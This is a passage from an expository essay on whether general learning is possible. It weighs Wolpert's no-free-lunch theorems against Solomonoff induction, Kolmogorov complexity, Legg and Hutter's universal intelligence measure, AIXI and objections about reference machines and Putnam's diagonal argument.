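These replies all rely on the world having structure. Wolpert agrees that some algorithms do better than others in practice, but he argues that knowing the distribution of problems is non-uniform isn't enough to choose an algorithm. Suppose the taster has tried six of the eight bowls of oatmeal and all six were bad. If six bad bowls were always followed by two tasty ones, the distribution would be very far from uniform, but the best guess would be that the next bowl breaks the pattern.

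Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost distinguished two assumptions in a 2005 paper on meta-learning (learning which learning methods work), as Sterkenburg and Grünwald report. The "weak assumption of machine learning" is that the process that presents us with learning problems does not make them all equally likely. The "strong assumption" is that we know the actual distribution of problems, explicitly or implicitly, at least to a useful approximation. Wolpert points out that the weak assumption favours no particular algorithm. Yudkowsky needs something closer to the strong assumption, and he asserts it when he says that long runs of heads tend to continue.

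Wolpert argues that the theorem also applies to learning from experience which methods work, because this is another learning problem. Suppose Professor Smith's search algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most problems so far. One rule predicts that Smith's will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones's will start to win. Over all possible universes, the two rules do equally well.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state this result as a "meta-no-free-lunch" theorem. For example, each canteen in a row might have its own labelling of the eight kinds of oatmeal as tasty or not, and a visitor might learn the complete labellings of the first ten canteens. If every possible row of canteens is equally likely, all 256 labellings remain equally likely for the eleventh, even if the first ten were identical.

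They argue that evolution can't avoid the problem either, and illustrate this with a toy model. Each creature in an infinite population has a built-in function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. Every day brings one number, and only the creatures whose function returns that same number survive. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors give the right answers for those three. If the population began with every possible function in equal proportions, only 1 in 19 of the remaining creatures will survive a new number on the fourth day, the same fraction as if there had been no selection.

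A different starting population would change the result. The function that returns every number unchanged fits all three days, and so does *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), reduced to its remainder after division by 19. Given the number 0, this second function returns 9, and the creature dies. If simpler functions were more common at the start, more creatures would survive the fourth day. Ebtekar and colleagues think something like this was true of real evolution, because molecules can form simple computing machines, and simple circuits would have arisen more often than complicated ones. On this account, evolution started with a bias towards simple functions that came from chemistry.

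### Algorithms that ask for a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to a different part of the sceptical argument. They doubt that it makes sense to say the universe assigns probabilities to learning problems, and they see no reason why Wolpert's critics should have to find the right probabilities. They argue that, in practice, people who use machine learning rely on local assumptions about their particular problem. They give these assumptions to the algorithm as a *model*, which may be a set of candidate hypotheses or a prior.

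Their leading example is empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. Suppose a model has |*F*| hypotheses, the learner sees *n* examples, and past and future cases come independently from the same distribution. Then, whatever that distribution is, the expected error of the chosen hypothesis exceeds that of the best one in the model by at most

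√(ln |*F*| / 2*n*)

Suppose a baker has 1,000 loaves to learn from and 1,000 candidate rules for when a loaf is done. On average, the error rate of the rule the baker ends up with will be at most 6 percentage points higher than that of the best candidate. With a million candidates, this bound rises to only 8 points. But if loaves have twenty yes-or-no features and the baker considers every possible rule based on them, the bound is about 1,900 points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound no longer guarantees anything, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies.

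This kind of guarantee also helps with Wolpert's example of anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms, trains each one on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and keeps the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation does the same but keeps the one that does worst. Wolpert points out that the two perform equally well on average over all possible problems. He calls cross-validation a formal version of the scientific method and says that scientists who prefer it must be assuming something about the distribution of problems, though nobody has managed to write the assumption down.

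Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply with a guarantee for a simple version of cross-validation, in which each of *m* algorithms is trained on half of the *n* examples and tested on the other half. The algorithm with the lowest test error has an expected error at most √(ln *m* / *n*) above that of the best of the *m* algorithms. With ten algorithms and 1,000 examples, this is about 5 percentage points. Given enough data, anti-cross-validation picks the worst algorithm.

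Both claims can be true. In a world without regularities, every algorithm on the list is wrong half the time, so it makes no difference which one we keep. Where the algorithms do differ, cross-validation can do much better than anti-cross-validation, but the same guarantee limits any advantage in the other direction to those 5 points. This comparison counts errors on seen cases too, which matters little in large problems. Wolpert himself speculates that such unequal margins might one day justify cross-validation.

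These guarantees don't show whether the model is any good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model needs its own justification, which will rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions. They see this as the problem of induction. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that logic can't prove that the future will resemble the past, and that appealing to past experience assumes what it is supposed to show. They think the theorems restate this problem for machines without making it worse.

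Their defence works well for the methods that statisticians use, but a general agent is a harder case. A person who supplies a new model for each new field does much of what a general agent would have to do alone. If the agent chooses its own models, the whole agent is again a fixed rule that turns data into answers, and the theorems apply to it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald themselves note that with deep neural networks, the method is much harder to separate from the model.

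Such an agent needs some bias, but the bias can be very weak. A predictor could divide its prior equally among a million hypotheses about a sequence of coin flips. Its total penalty would then exceed that of the best hypothesis by at most 20 bits, however long the sequence, so it would predict well if any one of them did. But it can't keep adding hypotheses indefinitely. If it gives equal weight to every possible sequence of 100 flips, its penalty is 100 bits whichever one occurs, the same as if it had given heads a 50% chance on every flip. The theorems rule out a learner that assumes nothing, but they don't establish how little a learner can assume and still succeed.

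## Can a preference for simplicity serve as a universal bias?

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that general learning requires only that the world has some structure, and that the learner doesn't have to know beforehand which kind. Their evidence is Solomonoff induction, the most general of the four coin predictors that Yudkowsky compared. Ray Solomonoff's method, published in 1964, turns Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, into an exact prior.

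IQ tests rely on the same advice. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the paper in which Legg and Hutter define their measure of intelligence, gives the example of continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, because the *k*th number is 2*k*. But the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. The first formula is obviously simpler, but a universal learner needs a definition of "simpler" that applies to every hypothesis.

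### Measuring simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : U(*p*) = *x* }

Here *x* is the string, *p* is a program, and U is the reference machine, the computer or programming language we use to measure program length.

Lattimore and Hutter compare two strings of a million bits. The first consists entirely of ones, so "one million ones" describes it completely, and a very short program can print it. The second records a million coin tosses, and its shortest description is probably about a million bits long. The phrase "a million coin tosses" isn't specific enough to describe it, because the phrase fits a huge number of strings and a program has to produce exactly the right one.

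A string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This length depends on the programming language, since a language could use a single letter to stand for one particular random string. But a program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter of fixed length, so switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant. No algorithm can compute K for every string, though ordinary file compressors give a rough upper limit.

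### Most strings have no short description

There are eight three-bit strings but only seven shorter ones, namely 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11 and the empty string. Even if each of the seven were a program for a different three-bit string, one three-bit string would have no shorter description.

The same counting argument works for longer strings. There are 2<sup>100</sup> strings of 100 bits. Shortening one by 10 bits or more requires a program of at most 90 bits, and there are only 2<sup>91</sup> − 1 of those. So fewer than 1 in 512 of the strings can be shortened that much. The same limit holds for strings of a million bits. At either length, fewer than 1 in 500,000 strings can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

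This helps to explain the no-free-lunch theorems. If there are two labels, we can write any labelling of a thousand inputs as a string of a thousand bits. If we pick a labelling uniformly at random, the chance is more than 99.8% that no program can shorten its string by even 10 bits. Nearly all of these problems therefore contain almost nothing to learn. Lattimore and Hutter consider such problems no more interesting than predicting coin flips.

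### A prior made from coin flips

Suppose some program of at most ℓ bits generates everything a learner will ever observe, and the observations so far form the string *x*. Rathmanner and Hutter begin with a principle they credit to Epicurus, which is to keep every explanation that fits the observations. They treat every ℓ-bit string as a program, give each the same probability, 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, and discard those whose output doesn't begin with *x*.

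This treats all programs of ℓ bits equally, but shorter programs get an advantage because we can pad them. Adding bits after the end of a program doesn't change what it does. If ℓ is 10, a 3-bit program has 128 padded versions among the 1,024 strings, while an 8-bit program has only four. The first program therefore has a probability of 1/8 and the second 1/256. In general, a program of *L* bits gets 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, whatever ℓ is. We can now let ℓ grow without limit and write

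M(*x*) = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> 2<sup>−length(*p*)</sup>

where the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, leaving out the padded versions so that no program counts twice. M(*x*) is the prior probability that the observations begin with *x*.

M(*x*) is also the probability that the reference machine's output will begin with *x* if we flip a coin to choose each bit of its program. If we used the coin flips directly as observations, all strings of the same length would be equally likely, as the no-free-lunch theorems assume. But if we run the flips as a program, a string of a million ones becomes far more likely than a typical string of that length, because a short sequence of flips is enough to produce it. Indifference between programs therefore leads to a preference for simple outputs. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, though one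 can ask why we should be indifferent between programs.

To predict the next bit, Solomonoff induction compares the programs that continue *x* with a 1 to those that continue it with a 0:

P(next bit is 1) = M(*x*1) / (M(*x*0) + M(*x*1))

Suppose only two programs fit the observations, one of 20 bits that continues with a 1 and one of 30 bits that continues with a 0. The shorter program has 2<sup>10</sup> times the weight of the longer one, so the probability of a 1 is 99.9%. The longer program has the remaining 0.1%, but if the next bit is a 0, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight.

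### At most a hundred mistakes

Suppose that a 100-bit program generates an endless sequence, and that a learner always guesses the bit that Solomonoff's prior makes more probable. The learner will make at most 100 mistakes.

The programs start with a total weight of at most 1. Each wrong guess removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that favoured the wrong bit had at least that much and now drop out. After *m* mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. But the 100-bit program that generates the sequence never drops out, so the remaining weight is always at least that program's weight, 2<sup>−100</sup>. Hence *m* can't be more than 100.

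A baker with a new customer can use the same method. The baker considers four hypotheses: starting on day 1, the customer comes every day, every second day, every third day or every fourth day. The baker gives these the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, and so weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the total weight for a visit equals the total weight against, the baker predicts a visit. In fact the customer comes every fourth day.

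| Day | Hypotheses left | Weight for a visit | Weight for no visit | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | 1 | 0 | Visit | Visit |
| 2 | All four | 1/2 | 1/2 | Visit | No visit |
| 3 | Every 2nd, 3rd or 4th day | 1/4 | 1/4 | Visit | No visit |
| 4 | Every 3rd or 4th day | 1/8 | 1/8 | Visit | No visit |
| 5 | Every 4th day | 1/8 | 0 | Visit | Visit |

The true hypothesis has a three-bit code, and the baker makes three mistakes, the most that the argument allows. Every prediction from day 5 on is right.

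No predictor could have a much better guarantee. For any predictor, there is a 100-bit string that it gets wrong at every step, and a program that stores and prints that string needs only slightly more than 100 bits. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* therefore calls the limit tight, in a sense.

The bound doesn't specify when the mistakes will occur. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a sequence that repeats the same complicated image. If the image takes about a million bits to describe, the bound allows about a million mistakes. But once the learner has seen the image, a very short program can produce the rest of the sequence by copying it. Rathmanner and Hutter give a second bound, on future mistakes, which depends mainly on how much information the learner still needs to describe the environment, given what it has already seen. After the image has appeared once, the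 learner needs very little.

A computable predictor can't have such a guarantee for all computable sequences. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof based on an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that runs it and always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability (or either bit, if the probabilities are equal). The resulting sequence is computable by a program hardly longer than the predictor itself, but the predictor never learns to predict it. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because no program can run it.

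### When chance plays a part

Most real sequences are partly random. Let μ be the true probability distribution over sequences, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. We can build Solomonoff's prior as a mixture of all such distributions, each with weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>. Up to a constant factor, this gives the same result as the coin flips. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that

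Σ<sub>*t*</sub> E[(*m*<sub>*t*</sub> − μ<sub>*t*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + constant

Here μ<sub>*t*</sub> is the true probability that bit *t* is a 1 given the bits before it, and *m*<sub>*t*</sub> is the probability that Solomonoff induction gives. E is the average over all the sequences that μ might produce. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the right-hand side is about 35, plus the constant. Ignoring the constant, the two probabilities will on average differ by 10 percentage points or more at most about 3,500 times, even if the sequence never ends.

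Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, turned this into a bound on errors. He compared Solomonoff's predictor with an informed one that knows μ. Both guess at random according to their own probabilities, so a predictor that gives 1 a probability of 70% will guess 1 seven times in ten. If the informed predictor makes *E* errors on average, the other makes fewer than

*E* + *H* + √(2*EH*)

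where *H* is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. For a 100-bit environment, *H* is about 69, again ignoring the constant. Where the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, Solomonoff's makes at most about 1,250 more, or 12%. Where the informed predictor makes a million errors, the excess is at most about 11,800, or 1.2%.

Even if no program can compute μ, the total penalty of Solomonoff's predictor on any sequence exceeds that of a given computable predictor by at most about the length of that predictor's program. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, is a very short program, so the total penalty of Solomonoff's predictor will never be much higher than that of Laplace's rule. This guarantee extends the 20-bit limit for a predictor with a million equally weighted hypotheses.

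### Learning from a single batch of examples

Solomonoff's predictor gets feedback on each guess before making the next, but the learners in the no-free-lunch theorem get one batch of labelled examples and no further feedback. Lattimore and Hutter asked whether a preference for simplicity also helps these learners.

They first proved that there is a free lunch if problems come from Solomonoff's prior. Suppose the inputs are all the strings of *n* bits, there are two labels, and the learner sees all but a fixed number of the labels. Then, if *n* is large enough, some algorithm has an expected loss below 1/2, the expected loss from guessing. In the proof, the algorithm predicts 1 for all unseen inputs if every label it has seen is 1, and otherwise does at least as well as guessing. This works because "every label is 1" keeps a fixed share of the prior however many inputs there are, while a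 labelling with a few exceptions becomes less probable as the number of places to put them grows.

Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". The learner has to see nearly all the labels, and its advantage over guessing may be tiny. They doubt that even the best algorithm would do well under Solomonoff's prior without good training data.

They then designed a classifier that finds the simplest labelling consistent with the training data and uses it to label all the other inputs. The complexity of a labelling is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that turns the list of inputs into the list of labels. If each label is the last digit of its input, the labels may look random, but the program is still short.

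Their example has sixteen inputs, from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label for each is its first digit. Suppose the classifier sees the labels of the first eight inputs, from 0000 to 0111. These are all 0, so the simplest consistent labelling is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. But if a coin toss for each input decides whether the classifier sees its label, it will probably see some labels of each kind, find the right rule and make no mistakes. The chance that it sees none of the labels for the eight inputs that begin with 1 is 1 in 256. Lattimore and Hutter add that with so few inputs the result can depend heavily on the reference machine, but they expect this problem to disappear for natural machines once there are more than about a thousand inputs.

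For random training data, they prove a general bound. If there are *n* inputs, which themselves form a simple list, and the classifier sees the labels of a small fraction θ of them, then its error rate on the rest is at most roughly

2K(*f*) / (*n*θ)

where K(*f*) is the complexity of the true labelling. Suppose there are a million inputs, the classifier sees a tenth of the labels, and a 500-bit program produces the true labelling. The bound is then about 1%, and the constants in the full version could add another percentage point or so.

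The proof uses the fact that random coin tosses can't be compressed. The classifier's labelling matches the truth on all the training data, so any input on which they differ must be one that the coin tosses left out of the training data. If there were many such inputs, we could use two short programs, one for each labelling, to identify a large set of inputs that the tosses all left out, and so compress the record of the tosses. Since that is impossible, the set must be small.

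This result supports Rathmanner and Hutter's claim, but it adds that the world needs some structure and the learner's examples must be varied enough to reveal it. For example, a baker who has only baked in winter may have the right preference for simple rules and still misjudge how long dough takes to rise in July.

### From prediction to action

A predictor's guesses don't change the sequence it is predicting, but an agent's actions can change what it observes next. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

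Their first example is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. But an agent that keeps count might find that each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, and would then do better by guessing two heads.

Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff's prior with planning. It starts by giving every computable environment μ a weight of 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, and it updates these weights as observations and rewards come in. Before each action, it evaluates every possible future in each environment and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, though Rathmanner and Hutter report promising results from a practical approximation.

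According to *Universal Intelligence*, AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in any environment where this is possible for a general agent. The last condition is a serious restriction. In one environment, an agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to a lifetime of rewards and the other to a locked room with none. In a second environment, the doors are swapped. A short program can describe either environment, but any agent that does well in one is stuck forever in the other. A wrong prediction adds only one mistake to the total for Solomonoff's predictor, but a wrong action can deprive an agent of all future rewards, so AIXI has no general guarantee like the predictor's limit of 100 mistakes.

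Legg and Hutter also accept that a sound preference for simplicity can lead to a bad outcome. In another of their games, a questioner puts twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player will be answering yes, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed, given what the agent has seen, even if they sometimes fail.

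### A score across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives each action a probability, based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives each observation and reward a probability in the same way.
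- *E* is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is its weight.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

A uniform average, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, is impossible here because there are infinitely many computable environments, and if they all had the same weight, it would have to be zero. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, an environment with a 10-bit program counts for about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit program.

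Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is complicated enough to have a tiny weight and Deep Blue fails at even the simplest other games. Legg and Hutter give a higher score to a crude learner that records which actions have been rewarded after each observation, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

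They then improve this learner step by step. One weakness is that it considers only the next reward. On a playground slide, for example, resting at the bottom always earns a small reward, while climbing earns nothing but leads to a bigger reward on the way down. In their version, an agent that keeps climbing collects more than five times as much as one that always rests. An agent that looks two rewards ahead will discover this and will generally score higher. AIXI scores highest, because it is designed to maximise exactly what the measure adds up.

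The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not how difficult it is. A very complex environment might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter chose complexity because they wanted agents to benefit, on average, from using Occam's razor.

Legg and Hutter thought people might score no higher than some machine learning algorithms. A person should be able to exploit the patterns in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. Such a result would fit Hassabis's distinction between general and universal intelligence. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

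### How much structure does a learner need?

There is plenty of evidence that the world has some structure. Rathmanner and Hutter point to programs that compress images by finding repeated patterns and that work particularly well on natural scenery. The counting argument shows that these programs would almost always fail if natural scenes were typical strings of bits.

The bounds on mistakes, however, assume a specific kind of structure, in which a program generates the sequence or at least computes its probabilities. Legg and Hutter think this is reasonable, because there is no evidence that a computer couldn't simulate the physical universe. Sterkenburg replies that computability is still an inductive assumption, although a very general one, and that it is hard to judge whether it holds in nature. One could instead rely on the other guarantee, that Solomonoff's predictor does nearly as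 well as any computable predictor on every sequence. Sterkenburg accepts this guarantee but points out that no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, so it isn't a method available to us.

The amount of structure in an environment also matters, because the bound on a learner's mistakes grows with the length of the shortest program for that environment. Lattimore and Hutter call the preference for simplicity universal because it doesn't favour one style of structured problem over another, but Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between it and specialised methods that use background information can be large. If the shortest program for an environment were a gigabyte long, the bound would allow eight billion mistakes. A learner that started with half of that program built in would have a bound of about four billion.

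## Is the preference for simplicity justified, and is it universal?

According to Sterkenburg, the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity says that Solomonoff's approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. If it does, everyone who makes predictions should start from Solomonoff's prior, whatever the world is like. The reply to the no-free-lunch argument requires only a learner whose bias is weak enough to do well on a wide range of the problems in our world. So some objections defeat the claim that Solomonoff's approach solves the problem of induction but hardly affect the case for general learning.

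### Simple in which language?

Which prediction counts as simplest can depend on the programming language. Suppose you have seen ten zeros and have to predict the next digit. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that a two-line Python program prints zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then ones takes a few more lines. This seems to explain why we expect another zero, but another language could have a single command for "ten zeros, then ones" and need a longer program for zeros forever.

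The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point in 1955 with emeralds. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. In a language where "grue" is a basic word, "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green" is in English.

Suppose that in an ordinary language, a program that prints zeros forever takes 10 bits, and one that prints ten zeros followed by ones takes 30. If these were the only two programs left after ten zeros, the odds on another zero would be about a million to one (2<sup>20</sup>). In what Neth calls a "gruesome" language, where the two lengths are swapped, the odds would be a million to one on a 1.

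Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that the choice of language matters only up to a constant, because an interpreter written in one language can run programs written in another. In the gruesome language, the program that prints zeros forever takes 30 bits. A learner who uses that language will therefore make at most 30 mistakes on an endless run of zeros, even if the language also has short commands for switches at many other points.

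This reply is reassuring only if the constant is small. If the interpreter takes a million bits, the limit for a 100-bit environment rises from 100 mistakes to 1,000,100. A baker who makes one prediction a day could then be wrong every day for more than 2,700 years without exceeding it. A computer that receives a million digits a second could make that many mistakes in about a second, but a language can have a constant of a billion billion bits. Sterkenburg explains that the difference in complexity per digit approaches zero if we fix two languages and let the data grow, but can be as large as we like if we fix the data first and then choose the languages.

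Several people have looked for a natural choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined universal machines that simulate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones. He hoped the process would settle into a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on the choice of machine as a serious flaw. According to Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, he later accepted the choice as a subjective way to include prior information.

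The forum post *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* traces the problem to the use of program length, which depends on a hypothesis's syntax rather than on what it claims about the world. It suggests that we may end up using Solomonoff induction with a language that makes it easy to specify which things exist under a hypothesis.

Solomonoff's prior isn't an objective starting point, because it depends on the choice of programming language, and the theory doesn't pick one from the infinitely many available. But a general learner needs only one language that suits our world. Evolution or a designer could supply it, though the theory doesn't guarantee that either has.

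### What a bad prior does to an agent

A bad language causes a predictor to make extra mistakes, but it can harm an agent far more. Leike and Hutter show this for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. For any computable policy, such as a baker's habit of making the same white loaf every day, they construct a "dogmatic" prior. This prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the baker keeps the habit but never gives another reward once the baker breaks it.

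Suppose this world has 99% of the weight and an ordinary mixture of environments has the other 1%. AIXI then expects a new recipe to earn at most 1% of the maximum reward, so it will keep making white loaves as long as it expects more than that from them. Experience can't correct the mistake, because the two worlds look exactly the same to a baker who never changes the recipe.

The language behind this prior can be similar to an ordinary one. By Leike and Hutter's figures, it can run any program from the original language with about seven extra bits. Switching to this language would raise the limit on a predictor's mistakes by only seven, but it might lead AIXI to make white loaves forever.

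The difference arises because a predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, and so can learn from every mistake, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it took. AIXI does learn to predict how well its own policy will do, but not how well it would have done with a policy it never tried. Leike and Hutter describe a task that gives a reward for each correctly predicted digit. A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random. This doesn't happen if AIXI cares only about the next reward, because threats about the distant future then can't deter it.

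They also construct an "indifference" prior, for an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps. Suppose it lives for a million steps and has two actions at each. Every program in the new language starts with a million-bit code, one bit per step, and the two actions swap effects at each step where the bit is 1. All codes are equally likely, so AIXI expects the same reward from everything it could do, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This time the constant is a million bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", under which a version of AIXI with limited computing resources takes no action at all.

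These results also show that universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's score across all computable environments, depends on the reference machine. For some reference machines, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. For others, an AIXI built for a different machine scores close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that the dogmatic and indifference priors at least show which machines to regard as unnatural. They also consider requiring short interpreters between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but this leaves the same problem of choosing the reference machine.

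Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. Leike and Hutter mention BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum whatever the reference machine, but which has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also note an exception to their negative results. If an agent knows that it is in a certain kind of environment where no mistake is permanent, and it looks far enough ahead, its behaviour approaches the best possible.

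This objection applies to general intelligence as well as to the theory, because an intelligent agent has to act. A good predictor becomes a good agent only if it explores and its world is safe enough for it to survive exploring.

### Does the argument assume what it sets out to show?

Occam's razor can be practical advice, since simple hypotheses are easier to use. Sterkenburg's 2016 paper is about the bolder claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to lead us to the truth. He finds an argument for this claim in the literature on Solomonoff induction:

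1. Solomonoff's predictors have a distinctive preference for simplicity.
2. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable in essentially every case.
3. So predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

A predictor is reliable, in this sense, if its probabilities converge to the true ones. The phrase "in essentially every case" applies only when the source of the data is *effective*, which means that a program can approximate its probabilities from below, getting closer and closer.

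Sterkenburg then uses a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter about two ways to build a predictor. The first is Solomonoff's, which feeds coin flips to a universal machine. The second gives every effective source some weight, with weights that are themselves effective, and averages the sources' predictions. The theorem shows that the two methods produce exactly the same set of predictors. The first premise therefore means only that these predictors assume an effective source, and the second means that they are reliable if the source is effective. Sterkenburg concludes that their reliability follows from the assumption built into them.

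This kind of reliability doesn't require a preference for simplicity. The mixture predictor converges to the truth for any countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one, with any positive weights. In the previous section, the baker made three mistakes about a customer who came every fourth day. If the baker had assigned the four hypotheses their weights in reverse order, there would have been no mistakes. For a customer who came every day, the original weights would have produced no mistakes and the reversed weights would have produced one.

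One can reply that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable when there are infinitely many hypotheses. Their weights can't add up to more than 1, so at most a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of one in a thousand or more, and nearly all very long programs must have tiny weights. This is true in every programming language, but it doesn't determine which hypotheses get the most weight, and that ranking decides the prediction after a realistic amount of data.

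Hume was troubled by the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Solomonoff induction replaces it with a much more general assumption, that the source of the data is effective (computable). Sterkenburg sees little reason to treat effectiveness, a notion about what we can calculate, as a constraint on the world. Hume's problem therefore remains. But whether general intelligence exists doesn't depend on solving that problem, because a learner that assumes the world is lawful will do well in a lawful world even if it can't prove the assumption.

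### A sequence that defeats each predictor

Putnam's argument, published in 1963, was aimed at the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal logic of induction. Putnam required an inductive method to detect every computable pattern eventually and also to be computable itself, and he proved that no method can do both. His proof relies on the kind of program described in the previous section, which defeats a given predictor by repeating three steps:

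1. Run the predictor on the digits so far, and find the probability it gives to a 1.
2. If the probability is below 1/2, write a 1. Otherwise write a 0.
3. Add this digit to the sequence and start again.

The predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2. The table applies the steps to Laplace's rule of succession.

| Digits so far | Laplace's probability for a 1 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
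| None | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule alternates between 0 and 1. A child would notice the pattern, but the rule does slightly worse on it than a constant forecast of 50%.

We can easily improve the rule by giving 1% of the prior to the alternating sequence, as the pattern-spotter did with repeated HTT. But the improved predictor fails in the same way on another sequence, which begins 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 and alternates from the third digit on. We could add that sequence too, but there would always be another one to add.

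Practical predictors have the same limitation. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, notes that powerful general methods such as the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm can learn some complex sequences but not others.

Putnam's argument shows that no computable learner can succeed on every computable problem, so nobody can build a universal intelligence in that sense. The argument does much less to rule out success on a wide range of real problems. To defeat a particular brain this way, the environment would have to compute what that brain expects at every step and then do the opposite. The weather doesn't do this, though a clever poker opponent might manage it for a few hands.

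### Convergence or computability

Defenders of Solomonoff's predictor commonly give two replies to these objections, and Neth argues that the replies conflict. The first, to the objection about language, is that predictors based on different machines almost surely come to agree as the data grow. The second, to the objection that no computer can run the predictor, is that a computer can approximate it, for example by searching for short programs for a fixed time and using the best ones it has found.

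The predictors agree in the long run because any sequence that has positive probability under one of them has positive probability under all of them. But Putnam's argument shows that every computable prior gives zero probability to some infinite computable sequence. Two computable approximations can give zero probability to different sequences, and then their predictions need not converge.

Suppose Ann treats every digit as a fair coin flip, while Bob gives half of his prior to the fair coin and half to zeros forever. After twenty zeros, Bob is more than 99.9999% sure that every later digit will be a zero. Ann still gives that outcome a probability of zero, and more zeros will never change her mind. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalizes this. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first also gives positive probability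 to shared evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement.

Accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences would mean assuming that none of those sequences will occur, but Solomonoff's prior was supposed to assume nothing beyond computability. Neth also considers the reply that an agent's real probabilities are Solomonoff's and that the approximations are only tools for calculating them. He doubts that a physical agent can have a prior that no computer can calculate.

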